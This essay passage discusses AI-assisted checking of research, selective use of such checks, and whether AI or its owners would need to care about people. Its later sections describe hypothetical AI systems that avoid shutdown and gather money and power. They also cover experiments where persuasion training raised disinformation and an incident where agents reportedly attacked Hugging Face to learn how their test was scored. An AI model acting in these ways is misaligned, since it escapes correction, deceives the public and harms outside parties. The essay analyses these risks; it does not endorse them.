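Even a highly capable agent can't check a claim without the relevant evidence. In the 1990s an agent could have shown that Exxon's public statements contradicted published climate science, but it could not have found the company's internal projections. Nor could it have examined Charles River's proprietary models, which were closed to human critics too. Cheap checking may even encourage secrecy, because anyone with $50 can now look for faults in the data a firm releases, whereas releasing nothing only brings complaints about transparency. Journals and regulators can change that by refusing to consider results without data. Cheap agents make such a rule more useful because somebody will actually look at what the firm releases.

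Rerunning an analysis doesn't reveal selective reporting either. Varying the analytic choices, as the m-value does, identifies only unusual results, and reanalysis can't recover a study that a company never published.

Unequal access to AI probably matters less for published research than one might fear. The choice of tool matters, as the gap between Claude Code and Codex showed, but at tens of dollars a paper, a graduate student can afford the better one just as a trade association can. Private data create a more lasting inequality. A bank or an online retailer can study millions of its own customers, and outsiders without that data cannot check its findings, even with a better model.

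Finally, a successful check can change nothing if people don't hear about it. One senator had apparently never heard of the criticism of Charles River. *When AI Analysts Disagree* withholds the names of the ten papers to protect their authors' reputations, so people relying on those papers get no warning. Brodeur and Barbarioli, in *The Replication Engine*, point to spreadsheet errors that misled the debate about government debt in the early 2010s, and to a psychological theory about willpower that they say influenced policy for decades before systematic replications showed it to be largely false. They propose large-scale replication by AI. Its speed would help with errors like these, because a correction is more useful before a vote than ten years after it.

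Corrections have more effect when the reader needs the right answer. City Journal describes a charity that had found a 2021 study of technology clusters helpful in deciding what to fund. It hired an economist, Michael Wiebe, to extend the study, and he found coding errors that undermined the study's conclusions. The charity had its own money at stake, whereas a minister who cites a study to support a policy he already wants has no similar reason to pay for a check or welcome one.

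### Checks aimed at one side

A group with money at stake may also pay for checks on research it would like to discredit. The risk analyst Tony Cox, a former adviser to Donald Trump, has developed an AI tool for reviewing studies of pollution and health, with funding from the American Chemistry Council, the US chemical industry's trade association.

According to Cox's project summary on the council's website, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a “Causal Research Assistant”*, the tool reads a scientific article, examines the evidence for each causal claim and suggests improvements to the design, analysis or wording. The project began in 2023. A later version reviews each paper in a group on the claimed health effects of particular chemicals and compares them. A third, begun in 2025, checks papers against published standards for observational studies, in which researchers record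 what happens to people without deciding who is exposed to what. A pilot with authors and reviewers at the journal *Global Epidemiology* ended early because too few took part.

Cox presents the tool as a way to help science by separating what the data show from researchers' assumptions and judgments, documenting the reasons for its criticisms, and improving papers before publication. It is meant to address a real problem. People who live near a factory may be poorer and smoke more than people elsewhere, so a link between the factory's emissions and their illnesses may have another cause. Needless alarm about a chemical also does harm.

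EHN's *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt* presents the critics' case. The critics fear that the tool will automate an old industry tactic of raising doubts about the evidence against a pollutant so that regulators do less about it. The pollutants at issue include fine particles in the air and the industrial chemical PFOA. Cox's summary gives the critics some reason to worry, since it lists regulatory decisions among the intended uses.

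The tool could work as Cox intends and still have the effect his critics fear. Suppose there are 30 studies of a chemical. Twenty find harm and ten don't, and half of each group have a serious flaw. A tool that reviews all 30 without error leaves ten studies that find harm and five that don't, so the balance of evidence stays at two to one. If someone runs it only on the 20 that find harm, ten remain on each side and the science looks evenly divided. Every criticism in the second case is correct, but the choice of which studies to check misleads readers, just as the choice of which facts to state does in other cases of paltering.

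The standard of proof matters too. Nobody can run a trial that exposes people to soot for 20 years, so the evidence about pollution will always be largely observational. A reviewer can always object that some unmeasured difference between people explains the result. Balani and Panda's experiment showed that a language model told to be harsh will readily find such objections.

Outsiders could test the tool's fairness by running it, with the same instructions, on studies that found no harm, including industry-funded ones. They could also run it on the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. If it rated that evidence inconclusive, its standard would be too strict for deciding what to regulate. Environmental groups could build their own tool and use it on the industry's research. Regulators would then need time to read two large sets of criticisms, many of them accurate, and that delay could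 be enough for a company that only wanted to postpone a rule.

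## Whether AI systems or their owners need to care about other people

A company pays to delay a regulation because regulators and voters can still hurt it. AI makes persuasion cheaper, but it could also reduce how much its owners need other people's agreement.

A person or system is instrumentally indifferent to others if its own goals give it no reason to promote or protect their welfare. This is different from disliking them. A farmer who has bought a tractor may still be fond of his horses, but their health no longer affects his harvest.

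People who worry about AI make two claims. One is that a capable AI system would have no reason of its own to value human welfare. The other is that the owners of capable AI would lose their current practical reasons for looking after other people. Either claim could be true without the other. A perfectly obedient system could end its owner's dependence on millions of workers, while a disobedient one might be indifferent to everyone, including its owner.

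### Goals that leave people out

Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the best-known argument about the systems themselves. Like the argument that better reasoning can protect false beliefs, it assumes that ability can serve almost any goal. But some things help with nearly any goal. A system can't finish a task if somebody switches it off, and most projects go better with more money, computing power and influence. Systems with very different final goals would therefore pursue the same intermediate ones, which researchers call instrumental convergence. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how a system that sets its own subgoals might discover that money and power are useful for everything, and accumulate them without moral constraint.

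Protecting human welfare helps an AI system achieve its goals only in some circumstances. A system would have reason to keep people healthy while it depended on them to run power stations, and to keep them content while they could switch it off. Neither reason would apply once it could operate without their help and they could no longer interfere with it.

The argument shows that concern for people doesn't follow from intelligence, but not how likely any particular system is to lack that concern, because developers don't choose goals at random. It also assumes that a system has stable goals, but giving a language model a short persona can change what it seems to be trying to do.

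An AI system indifferent to other people would support an elite's narrative only while doing so served its goal. For example, a system with the goal of raising an oil company's share price would defend a false account of climate science for as long as the account kept the price up. An equally indifferent system working for an investment fund that had bet against the company would publish the evidence against that account. Such systems would expose a false narrative when their owners could gain from it, so the public could not rely on them to do so.

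Human employees are less predictable than AI systems, which has sometimes helped the public. Somebody leaked the draft of the Australian climate study, and Paul Bernstein talked about his regrets. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists as one attraction of AI for governments that a system they control won't challenge authority out of personal conviction, as an official might. This might also appeal to a company with something to hide. Replacing its analysts with indifferent systems would remove the employees most likely to expose it, although a court could still demand the systems' records.

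### What rulers and firms get from people

The claim about owners starts from the fact that powerful people have always needed others. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies look after ordinary people because they bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power, by voting or by revolting. Governments build schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax, and technology firms have offered free meals and laundry because skilled employees could leave.

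Machines could weaken a ruler's financial reason to invest in people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government takes 30% of everything people produce. If it spends one unit on training that raises their output by five units, it gets back 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units and comes out ahead. Now suppose machines take over much of the work, and the same training raises people's output by only two units. The government gets back 0.6 units, less than it spent. The training is still worthwhile for the country, because it costs one unit and produces two, but a ruler interested only in revenue would stop paying for it.

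Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. They expect governments to rely increasingly on taxes from AI companies and their largest customers. They would see it as a sign of the curse if governments began to depend on AI companies the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil, which provides about 75% of its revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

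Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to culture and government as well as the economy. They argue that these systems have served people tolerably well largely because the systems could not run without people. Workers have received about 60% of American national income for over a century. A government that recruits its police and soldiers from the public also can't treat people too badly, because those recruits can refuse orders or let somebody else overthrow it.

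Nobody has to plan the change. Firms and states adopt AI because their rivals do. Some remedies could also weaken the public's position. Displaced workers lose economic power over the government, and if they come to live on its payments, it also gains economic power over them.

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes the end of this mutual dependence as unlikely but catastrophic. European elites accepted democracy and welfare in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly because unrest threatened both their safety and their factories. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food. But a rich family with advanced AI could convert its car factory to make household robots, which would farm the family's land and provide its clothing and entertainment. The family would pay no wages and sell nothing, so the state would have little to tax. Carvalho also expects this separation to weaken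 the shared identity and empathy that might otherwise make the rich generous.

### What happened in oil states

Some countries already get most of their income from something other than their people's work, usually oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. Some of these states neglect their citizens far more than others, so the source of revenue alone doesn't determine how rulers behave.

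*The Intelligence Curse* quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had one autocrat in power for decades, and both earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children fell from 159 to 9 per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog find that credible threats of revolt led most Gulf monarchies, especially Oman, to build welfare states. Norway, which also shares its oil wealth widely, had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil.

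A ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may still look after them because he fears them or because institutions require it. Drago and Laine reply that AI would remove this fear, since a government with advanced surveillance and autonomous drones could detect and defeat almost any revolt. Some early evidence supports this. Carvalho cites research finding that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these purchases reduce unrest. If Drago and Laine are right, people would have to rely on institutions, and the Norwegian case suggests building them before the money arrives.

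More hopefully, AI could also make generosity very cheap, which the tax illustration leaves out. Suppose AI makes an economy ten times as large while the population stays the same. Giving everyone today's average income would then take only 10% of output. A ruler who cared slightly about his citizens, or worried slightly about the next election, might well pay that. He might not if he cared only about power, or if a rival state that spent the 10% on weapons would defeat him.

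The timing is also uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If machines remain poor at nursing, plumbing or soldiering for decades, elites will still need people for that long.

### Buying a majority

Elites that still need votes have another way to get them if persuasion is cheap. In one economic model, an elite can pay to change public opinion, and a law needs majority support. The elite's interests change with conditions, so it may want tariffs one year and free trade the next. It gains a fixed amount each year that the law suits it. Large shifts in opinion cost disproportionately more than small ones.

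Suppose the right law is worth $10 million a year to the elite, and shifting opinion by d percentage points costs d²/40 million dollars. A shift of 20 points therefore costs $10 million. Support for tariffs stands at 70%, the elite wants tariffs this year, and next year it is equally likely to want them or not. If opinion is evenly split, the elite can choose the law. Looking two years ahead, it has these options:

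| This year | Cost this year | Expected gain over two years, after all costs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave support at 70% | nothing | $15 million |
| Lower support to about 63% | $1.1 million | $16.7 million |

If the elite does nothing and later changes its mind, shifting support by 20 points would cost everything it stood to gain. If it has already lowered support to 63%, it can complete the shift for $4.4 million. So the elite pays to weaken support for a law it currently wants, because it may later want the opposite.

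An even split is the most useful state of opinion for a single elite, because a small shift in either direction produces a majority. The model counts an even split as the most polarised state, though people can be evenly divided without being hostile. The elite moves opinion further towards the middle when it cares more about the future or when persuasion is cheaper. In the example, the elite would leave support at 70% if persuasion cost twice as much.

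An elite can, however, have a reason to build agreement when it takes turns in power with a rival that always wants the opposite law. If support for tariffs is between 30% and 70%, next year's rulers can afford to reverse the majority whenever they need to. At 70% or more, reversing it would cost them at least as much as they would gain. An elite that governs this year with 65% support for tariffs will therefore pay about $0.6 million to raise support to 70%. Half the time, the law will still suit it next year, and its rivals will leave the law in place.

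Very cheap persuasion removes that reason. At a quarter of the original price, only a majority of 90% or more would be safe from the rival. At an eighth, the rival could afford to overturn even unanimous support. Large majorities would then protect neither elite, and over a long period both would prefer an even split that each could tip when in power.

In this model, a single elite benefits when the public isn't firmly convinced of anything, even something true that currently helps the elite. Cigarette companies also benefited from doubt, but they wanted it to protect one position rather than to keep their options open. The model assumes that opinion stays where an elite puts it until somebody pays to move it, but in the persuasion experiments, most of the effect of a single conversation disappeared within months. If elites have to keep paying to hold opinion in place, they gain less by shaping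 it in advance. The model also leaves out critics who never hold power but can use the same cheap tools.

### When consent is unnecessary

An elite that can easily win public consent has reason to tell more misleading stories, even for small advantages, unless it doesn't need that consent. A government that funded itself by taxing machines and used other machines as police could publish an accurate study showing that its policies harmed most of the population. If such a government lied less, it would be because the public was too weak to act on the truth.

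The two situations may come one after the other. Language models can already write and argue, while treasuries, armies and hospitals still rely on people. If AI keeps advancing in that order, elites will find it easy to persuade the public before they can ignore it, if they ever can. Kulveit and colleagues warn that states may gain great influence over culture just as they come to depend less on citizens, which would make it harder for people to organise in time.

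In that period, the most valuable narrative for an elite might be about the change itself. The elite could assure people that they will always receive a share of the wealth, without mentioning that they are losing the power to demand it. Even after that period, some audiences would still matter to the elite, such as foreign governments and the owners of rival AI systems. The elite would have reason to mislead them, but they would have the money and skill to check its claims.

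### Trade, legal rights and institutions

Economists have a standard reason to expect even a selfish and very capable party to trade with a weaker one. Suppose an AI system with a robot body can write 100 reports or repair 20 roofs in a day, and a person can write one report or repair one roof. The system is better at both, but in the time it takes to repair a roof, it could write five reports, while the person could write only one. If the system gives the person three reports for repairing a roof, both gain. On this view, neither the system nor its owner needs to care about the person to have a reason to trade with him.

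This works only while the system's time is scarce. If its owner can run another copy for less than the person's food costs, the owner will have the copy repair the roof instead. Trade based on comparative advantage can benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems might outbid people for land and energy, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grows. Carvalho thinks it could become more efficient to replace people even in the tasks where they have a comparative advantage, because people use energy too. Someone strong enough to take what he wants may also see no need to trade.

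Some scholars propose giving AI systems legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue, which would make taking from others less attractive. Without such rights, people can switch off or retrain a system at will. A system with goals of its own then has a reason to act against people first, and people who know this have a reason to shut it down. Suppose each side receives a payoff of 3 if both hold back, but 4 if it strikes alone. Each then has an incentive to strike. If reliable contracts let them trade, and trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from peace, holding back is worth 5 and neither side gains by striking first.

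Peace between people and an AI system would still depend on each side expecting the other to keep it, on people having something the system would buy, and on courts the system could not overpower. Those conditions might hold for a moderately capable system, but they become less likely as it gets more capable. Giving AI legal rights also wouldn't make its owners need workers.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that it is a category error to treat large models as developing, self-motivated agents, as much of this debate does. The essay compares them to markets and bureaucracies, which it calls social technologies because they reorganise relationships among people. A language model summarises an enormous body of human writing, much as a price summarises information about supply and demand. People have often talked about markets and governments as if they had minds,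 and in the essay's view they are now making the same mistake about AI.

This is a useful reminder that people within institutions decide how to use a model. But it is only partly reassuring, because the essay also says that markets and bureaucracies are regularly indifferent to individuals and sometimes harm them. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar observation, and fear that those institutions will become more indifferent when they no longer depend on human work. The comparison is also better suited to a model that answers questions than to an agent that plans and acts for days. An agent that breaks into a computer while carrying out a task creates a problem for the computer's owner whether or not the agent has anything like a motive.

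### Trained concern

The arguments from trade and legal rights are meant to show that an AI system would benefit from treating people well. If a system's goals include other people's welfare, it has reason to treat them well even without such benefits, just as parents don't need to gain anything from feeding their children. It also has reasons to acquire resources on their behalf, according to the argument about money and power. Developers try to produce goals like these in post-training by rewarding helpful and considerate answers.

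It is hard to tell whether training makes a model care about people or only behave considerately in situations like those it was trained on. The model that Howe and Carroll trained could cite principles about patience while recommending the opposite. Two other experiments give some idea of how well considerate habits survive, one when models reason longer and the other when developers train them to win over an audience.

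In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play games that economists use to study cooperation. In the public goods game, four players start with 100 points each and can keep them or put them into a shared pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among the players. Someone who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, so each player always ends up with more by keeping their points. But if all four contribute everything, each ends up with 200.

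OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96% of games when it answered directly, but in 33% when Li and Shirado made it reason through 15 steps first. Asking it to reconsider its answer also cut cooperation by more than half. They then compared ordinary models with versions built to reason before answering, in 100 games of each type. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose between keeping 100 points and giving them to the other, who receives double.

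| Ordinary model and reasoning version | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, then 16% | 96%, then 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, then 3% | 100%, then 2% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 3%, then 0% | 23%, then 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100%, then 96% | 99%, then 93% |

Reasoning reduced cooperation in all four pairs, but hardly at all in Claude, and DeepSeek's ordinary model rarely cooperated to begin with. This counts against a general rule that better reasoning makes a system selfish. Differences in training may matter more, though the experiment can't show which differences matter.

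Groups also earned less when their members reasoned more. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of four o1 players. In mixed groups, o1 took advantage of GPT-4o's contributions and earned more than it did, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less.

In another game, a model saw one player take points from a second and could give up a small amount to punish the taker. Exposing a company's misleading narrative is similar, because one person makes the sacrifice and mostly other people benefit. GPT-4o punished the taker 98% of the time, and o1, a reasoning model, did so 59% of the time. But the reasoning versions of Claude and DeepSeek punished more than their ordinary versions did, so there is no consistent pattern here either.

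### Training a model to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers reward a model for winning people over. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news. Another model, playing 20 different people, picked one message from each pair it was shown. The researchers trained the two writing models to write more like the messages that most of this audience preferred. A separate model then checked new messages for false or harmful content by comparing them with the product descriptions, biographies and articles they were based on.

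The trained models won between 50% and 58% of contests against their original versions. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons. After one form of training, disinformation appeared in 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts, up from 1.7%, and in 7.2% of its campaign statements, up from 5.7%. The researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

The increases are mostly small in absolute terms. The same training raised the share of Llama's sales pitches that misrepresented the product only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, although the posts became more popular. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more successful. So success with the audience and deception didn't always increase together. The audience was also artificial, except in one check where people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches 56% of the time.

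Still, the results give some support to the worry that a bank could mislead customers without deciding to if it rewards its AI assistant for selling loans. El and Zou add that such errors usually harm the public rather than the company, so the company has little reason to look for them.

### Why behaviour in tests says little about goals

Neither experiment shows that a model has a settled goal of its own, whether selfish or generous. Points in a game are worth nothing to a language model. Li and Shirado's instructions told the model how many points it would earn and said that other factors, such as trust and future interaction, were uncertain. A model trained on economics textbooks might respond as if this were an exercise whose known answer is to keep the points. In one trial, GPT-4o's own list of reasoning steps ended with ensuring self-interest, so it had partly assumed the conclusion.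 All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

Incidents outside the laboratory have real consequences but are just as hard to interpret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents seemed to have attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to understand how their test was scored. The agents may have had a lasting drive towards high scores, learned a habit from earlier tests, or used a strategy that made sense only in that test. As with Grok, failures attract more attention than successes, so a list of incidents can't show how often agents respect other people's interests.

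Claude's cooperation in 96 of 100 games likewise doesn't prove that it cares about anyone, since a model could have learned that cooperative answers please the people who rate them. Better evidence would come from observing whether one system protects people across many unfamiliar situations, even when this makes its assigned task harder. In some of those situations, the system should have no reason to think it is being tested.
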